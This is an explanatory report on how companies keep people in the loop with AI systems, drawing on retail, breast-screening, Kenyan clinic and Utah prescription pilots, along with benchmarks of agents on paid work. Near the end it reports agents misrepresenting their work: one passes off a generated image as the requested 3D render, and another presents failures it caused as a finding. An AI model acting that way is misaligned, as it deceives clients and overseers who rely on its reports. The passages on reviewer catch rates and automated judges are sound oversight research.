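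Presto broke these rules through what it told investors. Employing people abroad to enter orders would not have broken them by itself. Presto's executives expected these workers to raise accuracy to 95% or more, and drivers may be happy with that. Whether drivers knew about the workers was a separate issue, and Presto presented it as an advantage that they didn't notice them.

Amazon's Just Walk Out is a less clear case. In shops that use it, cameras and shelf sensors track what customers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave, without a checkout. In 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that over 1,000 people in India had worked on the system, and that about 700 of every 1,000 sales needed human review in 2022. Many people concluded that the shops were a trick, with workers in India watching shoppers live and adding up their baskets.

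Amazon denied this. It said that software produced the receipts, that its workers did not watch live video to produce them, and that they mainly labelled recordings to improve the system. It acknowledged that people checked some purchases when the software could not determine with confidence what a shopper had taken, but said this happened in only a small minority of visits.

The two accounts disagree partly about what the workers were doing. Almost every company that builds such a system needs people to label old video to train the model, but that work is not part of serving current customers. Workers who decide whether a shopper took one yoghurt or two are in the loop for that sale, even if they do it an hour after she leaves. The accounts also conflict over how many sales needed such a decision, which outsiders can't determine without Amazon's internal records.

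Amazon's position is closer to Waymo's than to Presto's, since Waymo also acknowledges its remote workers but won't say how often they help. A buyer or investor who wants to avoid another Presto should ask what percentage of cases a person worked on before the customer got the result, and make sure the answer includes contractors.

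## How do clinics combine AI with doctors?

Most AI systems that doctors use only score an image or display a warning and leave everything else to a person, so they are not agents. But unlike most other fields, medicine has tested how people and AI work together in large randomized trials that tracked patients' outcomes. In Sweden, radiologists using AI did far fewer readings without missing more cancers. In Kenya, AI advice improved clinicians' written decisions but has not clearly improved their patients' health.

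### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial tested whether one radiologist would be enough for most women if software assessed the scan first. A program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also supported the radiologists as they read the scans.

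About 90% of the scans went to only one radiologist each, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes about 110 readings for every 100 women, 45% fewer than the 200 needed when two radiologists read every scan. The trial reported a similar cut of 44% in reading workload, so its figure probably counts readings rather than hours. The time saved could be smaller if radiologists look longer at a scan when they know nobody else will check it.

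Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the latest results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They focused on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some of these tumours were already visible on the scan and others grew later. If dropping the second radiologist did harm, interval cancers should become more common.

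The figures below come from coverage of the trial in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), epocrates and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
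| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (about 82 compared with 93), but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The trial tested whether the AI arrangement was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse than the old method by more than a margin agreed in advance, and it was. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the result by reporting that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%.

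Radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening than the other group, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The other extra cancers might have shown up at a later screening, or might never have caused the woman any trouble. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging because screening is meant to find such tumours early, but longer follow-up is needed to show how many of them required treatment.

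MASAI measured radiologists and software together, so it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist contributes. Norwegian data on past scans give some idea. The version of Transpara that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, finding the other 13% would have depended on one radiologist, who therefore can't treat a low score as an all-clear. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, so a software update can change how many cancers depend on a single reader even if the clinic keeps the same rule.

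Screening with AI has also found more cancers in Denmark and Germany. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens, and in Germany it was 5.7 without AI and 6.7 with it. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. But the German study covered more than 460,000 women in everyday practice, which makes it less likely that MASAI's result was specific to the trial.

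### Warnings during the visit

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year of supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o during its first study, checks the electronic record while the clinician fills it in.

Here the model checks the clinician's decisions, unlike at an approval gate, where a person checks the model's proposals. When the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the record to the model, which returns a color. Green means no concerns, and yellow is a warning she can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before continuing, for instance because she has prescribed an antibiotic the patient doesn't need. She can still leave her decision unchanged.

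*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave an AI decision support tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

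The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits, which is a lot for software that costs a few cents per patient. But most of the errors remained. Based on the same figures, raters found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without AI and 49% with it.

In the first month, the tool had made little difference. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Treatment errors were only about 4% lower, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The unresolved rate fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The model had not changed, so much of the later benefit probably came from getting clinicians to see its warnings and act on them.

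An infant with low oxygen died during that first month, although the software had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because the pop-ups were not yet reliably visible.

OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the doctors who rated the visits. The blinding and random assignment protect against some of the bias this could cause. The ratings could still favor AI because the raters saw only written notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without. A fuller note can look like better care even if the patient gets the same treatment. The raters also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error.

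Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and over 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of the same tool, with patients' health as the main measure. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. Three of the authors worked for Penda and none for OpenAI.

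After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the others. The trial is consistent with a modest benefit but doesn't establish one. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and most people recover from those within two weeks even after a mediocre consultation, so better decisions may have made little difference to the results.

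The trial also recorded how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. An expert panel judged 92% of the advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice unjustified in 72% of cases.

This is the opposite of automation bias, since these clinicians often rejected correct advice. Some may have known things that the panel could not see in the record. In the earlier study, one clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. But such cases are unlikely to account for nearly three quarters of the responses. Letting clinicians make the final decision protected patients from a small amount of bad advice, but it also meant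 that they missed out on a good deal of sound advice.

The tool's effect on time is less clear. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without it in the first study, but 11 minutes in both groups in the later trial. A busy clinic would care about three extra minutes per patient almost as much as about the errors.

### Prescriptions renewed by software

Utah's experiment with prescriptions comes closest to a real agent. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI system has handled patients' requests to renew existing prescriptions. State and federal laws don't normally allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA, the federal drug regulator, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

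After the patient confirms that she is in Utah, the system reviews her prescription history and asks her clinical questions. It can renew about 190 common medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine, change the treatment or handle controlled substances. It passes uncertain cases to a doctor. The plan is for it to send all other renewals straight to a pharmacy.

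Utah wants to reduce doctors' involvement in AI prescription renewals in three phases. Phase 1 is an ordinary approval gate, in which a licensed practitioner has to authorize every request. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software renews drugs in that class without them. Drug Topics (2026) instead describes a review of the first 250 requests, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports a review of the first 250 patients. If there were twenty drug classes, reviewing 250 renewals in each would mean 5,000 reviews instead of 250.

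The state's terms for a similar pilot, run by Legion Health, reduce doctors' review in stages. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors check the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and their rate of agreement with the software must be above 98%. Doctors check the next 1,000 after they reach the pharmacy, with a threshold of 99%. After that, they review only a random sample each month.

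A review of 250 cases is likely to catch common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If the software made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of every 1,000, there would be a 78% chance that none of the first 250 contained it. Monthly samples would have the same problem unless they were large. The Legion pilot also relies on reports of complaints and harm, which may be the only way to discover such a fault.

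After five months, Doctronic's software had recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 66 | 6, where the doctor wanted more information |
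| Software escalated | 19 | 9, where the doctor thought it too cautious |

The six cases matter most because, if the software had acted alone, those patients would have received their medicine before anyone had, for example, checked a laboratory result. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would also fall short of the 98% threshold that Utah set for Legion.

However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. Some of the disagreements therefore reflect ordinary differences of opinion between doctors. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst, though a company may not be impartial about its own system's mistakes. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

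Agreement is also a limited measure because the doctors judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about a medicine the patient had started last month, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. Access to the patient's health record would help. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether to require such access for the pilot, and the slides list improved record requirements among later changes.

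The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the office in April to suspend the program immediately. The board objected that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep refilling a medicine without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The warning is a good argument against full automation but a weaker one against Phase 1, in which a doctor still authorizes each renewal. It also applies to any doctor who signs renewals without looking closely.

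In a status update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* confirmed that the pilot was still in Phase 1. It mentioned neither serious safety incidents nor robust evidence of benefit. Utah does not seem to have announced a move to Phase 2 since then. It is still adding pilots to the wider program, before the first one has shown that it can run safely with fewer doctors. By October, Nolla and August AI had joined Doctronic and Legion, and two large health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

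Michelle Mello, a health policy specialist at Stanford, warned that a company may be able to change its tool significantly after approval without the same scrutiny, TechTarget reports. If that happens, the first 250 reviews would apply only to an older version of the software. Utah could require a new round of reviews after each major update, but this would slow improvements.

### Before, after or only on some cases

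These systems bring people in at different moments, and each choice has its own cost.

| | What a person does before the AI's output | What a person does afterwards | Cases that no clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Nothing | One radiologist reads every scan, and a second reads those with the top score | None |
| Penda | Examines the patient and makes a decision | Keeps or changes the decision | None |
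| Utah, Phase 1 | Nothing for this renewal | Authorizes every request | None |
| Utah, as planned later | Nothing for this renewal | Handles escalated cases and reviews some others | Most routine renewals |

If clinicians decide before seeing the AI's advice, it can't influence their initial opinion, but they dislike changing their minds in front of a patient. Penda originally considered having the AI check each case when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it uncomfortable to take back, so Penda moved the warnings earlier.

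A doctor who acts after the AI, as in Phase 1 in Utah, can work faster because the software has already collected the facts, but she may be prone to automation bias.

Sending only selected cases to a person saves the most work but, like any escalation, fails when the software misclassifies an unusual case as routine. MASAI limited this risk by having one radiologist read every case and using the software only to choose which cases a second radiologist would read. Utah's later phases would remove the only doctor from most renewals, so MASAI's good results do not show that Utah's plan is safe.

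### Do doctors lose their skill?

A doctor who gets AI help with every case may become worse at working without it, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Randomized trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers had performed without AI, some before the centers introduced it and some after, according to The Decoder. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterward. The plausible range for this drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reports.

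Zhou (2025) notes in a review of the study that it was observational. It had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same months, so other changes at the centers could have lowered the rate. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may also have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences, such as the reason for the examination or how well the patient had prepared, can affect the rate too.

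It would also be surprising if experienced doctors had lost much of their ability within half a year. All the examinations took place between September 2021 and March 2022, according to ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills*. The doctors may instead have become less attentive because they had got used to the software pointing things out. That would be just as bad for a patient on a day when the AI was off, but probably easier to reverse than a real loss of skill.

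To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test both groups without AI on similar patients. If the AI group did worse at first but recovered within a few weeks, habit would be the more likely cause. The Decoder reports that experts have called for more rigorous studies and, in the meantime, regular practice without AI.

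Penda's first study suggests that AI can also improve skill. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among colleagues without it. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them, though they may partly have learned to write notes that it wouldn't flag. Penda's clinicians had to reach their own decision before they got feedback, whereas colonoscopy software points out growths while the doctor is still looking. This may explain why Penda's clinicians seemed to improve and the colonoscopy doctors seemed to get worse, but the two studies differed too much in their clinicians, tasks and measures to be sure.

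## Why do companies keep people in the loop?

Companies keep people in the loop mainly because agents' mistakes add up over a long task, and because some of those mistakes cost far more than paying an employee to check the work. Both reasons weaken as models improve. Other reasons, such as rules about who may open a customer's account or who is responsible for a prescription, have little to do with how capable the model is.

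### How mistakes add up

Suppose the online shop discovers that for months it has left the delivery charge out of its refunds. It asks an agent to find the affected orders, work out what it owes each customer, write to them and pay them. The job takes 100 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now an employee checks the work after every 10 steps. The agent completes 10 steps without a mistake with probability r = 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. If it does make a mistake, which happens with probability 1 − r, she notices and repairs it with probability c, her catch rate. Each stretch of 10 steps therefore ends well with probability r + (1 − r)c. There are ten stretches, so the whole job succeeds with probability

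(r + (1 − r)c)¹⁰

This is about 91% if she catches nine mistakes in ten, and 61% if she catches half. If she caught only 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands, it would be 42%, hardly better than having nobody check.

| Success per step | Steps in the job | No checks | Ten checks, c = 0.5 | Ten checks, c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 61% | 91% |
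| 99.9% | 100 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 37% | 61% | 91% |

Switching to a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes removes about as many errors as a reviewer who catches 90% of them, so a better model can replace the reviewer if the jobs stay the same length. But if the company then gives the model jobs that are ten times as long, each job will contain about as many mistakes as before, and a reviewer will be useful again. Users of coding agents have been doing something like this, giving agents larger tasks as the models improve.

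The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, which isn't quite true. An agent that uses the wrong delivery rate for one order will probably use it for all of them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 attempted tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the formula's assumptions held, tasks of similar length would have similar odds of success. When mistakes cluster, more jobs come out perfect than the formula predicts, but the bad ones contain many errors.

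The formula also assumes that repairs take no effort and always work, so it leaves out the reasons to check along the way rather than once at the end. Under that assumption, a single final check by a reviewer who caught 90% of faulty jobs would raise the success rate to 94%, compared with 91% from ten separate checks. In practice, she might have to redo 100 steps instead of 10, she could easily overlook one wrong rate in a pile of finished work, and the payments would already have gone out.

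Finally, the formula counts every missed mistake as fatal. Agents recover from many of their mistakes, for example when a test fails and they rewrite the code. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes as main reasons models can now do longer tasks. The 37% is therefore too pessimistic for work that an agent can test and correct as it goes, but closer to the truth for steps it can't undo, like sending money.

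### When a check is worth its cost

A company also has to decide whether each check is worth paying for. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, c the catch rate and k the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L per action. With one, the company still loses p × (1 − c) × L on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions, and it pays k for her time. The check is worthwhile if

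p × c × L > k

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of those, and each check costs $1, which is two minutes of work at $30 an hour. Checking then saves money only if a harmful action costs the company more than $2,000. At $10,000 per harmful action, each check prevents $5 of losses on average, compared with 50 cents at $1,000.

The same rule can set the threshold for an approval gate. If 3% of the shop's refunds are wrong and the employee catches half of them, a $1 check is worth making on any refund above about $67, assuming the shop loses the full amount of a wrong one. If a better model reduces the error rate to 0.3%, the threshold rises to about $667, and the refund for the $180 coffee grinder no longer needs approval.

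An automated check has a similar effect. Suppose a classifier blocks four out of five harmful actions before anyone sees them. The reviewer then sees one harmful action in about 5,000, and her $1 check breaks even only if a harmful action would cost the company $10,000. For a company with a good classifier, a reviewer's value depends on how many additional mistakes she would catch.

The rule leaves out the cost of refusing good actions. If the employee turns down one valid refund in 100, and each refusal costs the shop $20 in lost business, each check costs about 20 cents more on average. The rule also treats p and c as known, but c may fall along with p, because an employee who sees a mistake once a week is likely to become less attentive than one who sees ten a day.

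A company that follows this rule counts only the losses it expects to bear itself. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop keeps $180 and the customer bears the loss, so the shop may have no financial reason to check for that mistake. Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity shift some of these losses back to the company, so they can change how much supervision it pays for even if the agent stays the same.

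### Are people and AI better together?

Many companies also claim that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone, but experiments do not support this as a general rule.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

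The same researchers have since built a system that automatically updates the analysis, using only studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

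A hypothetical example shows how both results can be true. Working alone, an AI system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a person answers 80. When they work together, the person overrules the AI 15 times, correcting 4 mistakes and replacing 11 right answers with wrong ones. Together they get 83 right, which is more than she would alone but fewer than the AI would alone. Penda's clinicians in Kenya, who often rejected sound advice, may have lost some of the software's benefit in this way.

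People and AI seem to perform better together when they handle different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues found this by comparing different experiments, so the division of labor may not be the cause, and they call for controlled tests. The finding fits the Swedish screening trial, in which the software chose which scans a second radiologist would read.

Companies should not necessarily remove people wherever the AI scores higher. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The comparison is also harsh, because researchers pick the better performer after seeing the results, while a company has to choose beforehand. Finally, the experiments measure typical performance, and a short experiment would probably never include a rare disaster. An employee who lowers the average slightly but prevents one disastrous payment a year could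 still be worth her salary.

The new analysis has its own weakness because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. The close match with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand, makes a serious error less likely.

Chess is the traditional example of a successful partnership between people and machines. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and machines, beating teams that included grandmasters. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good method of working with a machine mattered more than the strength of the player. Supporters of human-AI teams have repeated the story ever since, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner probably adds little or nothing at normal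 playing speed. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, most top games now end in draws.

Chess therefore fits the experimental finding quite well. People improved on the machine's play while they still had knowledge it lacked, but no longer did once it overtook them. However, a chess program has complete information about the board and an exact definition of winning, while an AI agent handling refunds often lacks both the full facts of a case and a clear definition of a good outcome.

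### Tests on whole paid jobs

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how much paid work an agent can do on its own. It is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization that warns about risks from AI, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as an animated advertisement for a tree surgeon or a floor plan based on a scanned drawing. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent gets the client's instructions and files, and trained reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

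| Date | Best agent | Projects done to an acceptable standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November score comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the latest ranking. The best score has doubled about every three months, but the record depends heavily on one model. The next two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each completed about 21%.

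Someone still has to check every result, which reduces the savings. Suppose a firm orders 100 projects that would cost $200 each from a freelancer. It has the agent try all of them first, at $30 per attempt, and pays a reviewer $20 to check each result. That comes to $5,000. The firm then pays freelancers $11,800 for the 59 projects that failed. It has spent $16,800 instead of $20,000, so it saves 16% although the agent completed 41% of the projects. (It would save more if the freelancers could build on the agent's failed attempts.)

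Replacing the reviewer with software does not work well yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client might, and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. Its paper, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that the judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, while human reviewers passed 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and the humans 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but greatly overrated the new ones.

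One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this could happen. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. The agent's 3D model was malformed, so the agent made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered that instead. An automated judge would have to open the model in the right program to discover this, and using such programs is among the things agents do worst. The judge is therefore likely to fail on the same projects as the agent. This is a strong reason for people to review finished work, at least until automated judges can use these programs.

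The test also leaves out much of what freelancers do, because it excludes projects that require talking to the client, physical work or long-term follow-up. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that tasks in such tests are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean an agent could take over a whole profession.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave models its own staff's tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and scored the results against the standards for human employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could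 not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard. Fable 5.2 fell short even though it completed 41% of the freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Epoch may be more demanding, but its tasks also require models to gather context for themselves, such as the house style for a chart, whereas the freelance projects come with everything the agent needs.

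### The case that people are a passing stage

Because scores are rising this fast, some people think human involvement is temporary. On this view, companies employ reviewers while agents are unreliable and will drop them task by task as the agents improve. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

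METR's time horizons are the most common evidence for this view. METR times skilled people on more than 100 tasks, mostly in software, and has an agent attempt each one six times. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time for AI models' time horizons of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 16 hours or more. METR's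 tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

A company thinking of removing its reviewers has more use for METR's 80% time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability, than for its 50% horizons. The 80% horizons are much shorter. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's at 27 minutes, measured by how long the task takes a person, compared with nearly five hours at 50%.

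METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require far more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the step-by-step argument gives a rough estimate. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute, its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/H), where H is its 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this formula gives the following.

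| Success rate the company needs | Longest suitable task | Doublings until that reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 1.6 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 9.4 |

If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months at every level of reliability, agents would go from completing 16-hour tasks half the time to completing them 99% of the time in about two years, and 99.9% of the time in a little over three. METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow a similar trend, since the lengths of tasks that agents complete 50% and 80% of the time have grown at similar rates. This makes it quite plausible that keeping people in the loop is a passing stage for software tasks with clear goals.

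The true wait is probably longer, because the same calculation gives Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate. Agents fail completely on some short tasks, so high reliability is harder to reach than the formula implies.

Task length is also a poor guide to difficulty for agents in many kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. In minutes, they could finish some programming or digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that are quick for people, such as writing down music by ear. A company therefore can't assume that all short tasks are safe to leave unreviewed.

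METR warns that an 8-hour horizon would not let agents take over every job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and its estimates of how long people take are closer to the times of a newly hired contractor than of someone who knows the project. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. In other fields, METR found similar growth in horizons, but from very different starting points.

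In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, takes a position between the two sides. He considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but finds its gaps harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He asked it to set up a business that would need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about planned park and water projects, and read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. It is unclear whether anyone will pay for the service. If it works, a person will still be in the loop, but only for a few minutes a month and with very little knowledge of what the system does the rest of the time.

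People may also move to other work as agents take over what they do now. In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described the economic question as whether AI capability grows faster than people's comparative advantage, the work they do relatively best. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* reported that AI-related projects on the freelance site Upwork had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI did the research with Upwork, and both companies gain if freelancers think AI creates work for them. Such projects could also grow while the amount of other work falls.

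### What better models don't change

Some reasons for keeping people have little to do with how often the agent makes an ordinary mistake.

| Reason | Does it weaken as models improve? |
|---|---|
| Rare cases | Partly, but more use brings more of them |
| Missing context | Only if the agent can find the information |
| Access rights | No, because the company decides them |
| Liability | Hardly, because it depends on laws and contracts |
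| Customer preference | Perhaps, as customers get used to agents |
| Caution about unknown risks | Slowly, as the agent builds up a record |

Better models can handle more of the unusual cases, so the share that needs a person should fall, but the total number may not fall as deployments grow. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold. To manage with the same number of remote assistants, it would have to cut the help each car needs to a fifth of the current level.

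Missing context is a different problem, because even a very intelligent agent can lack a necessary fact. Suppose a shop manager promised a large client that he could return goods after the deadline. If she wrote this in the client's file, a better agent with access to the file could find it and approve the refund. If she told only one colleague, then even with a better model, the agent would have to know to ask, and someone would have to be there to answer. Companies can reduce this problem by writing more down, but much of what experienced employees know would take more effort to record than it would save.

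Even when the information exists, a company may not want the agent to have it. A shop can keep its bank password from an agent for the same reason it keeps the password from most employees. A more capable agent can also do more damage with the same password, so capability alone doesn't justify wider access. If only the finance manager can release payments above $10,000, she stays in the loop no matter how well the agent keeps the accounts.

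A company may keep a person in the loop because of legal requirements or liability, even if she doesn't improve the decisions. Some laws require a licensed professional to decide, which is why Utah had to waive its own rules before software could renew prescriptions. In other cases, a company wants an employee's signature so that it can show it took care, or so that somebody else takes the blame. A company that wants a signature for these purposes has little reason to check whether the employee is catching mistakes.

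Customers may also want a person because they are upset or want someone with the authority to make an exception. Klarna went back to hiring support staff after customers complained about quality. Part of this preference is for competent help, and that part will fade if agents get better at solving problems. But some customers, such as someone handling a dead husband's account, may still want to talk to a person.

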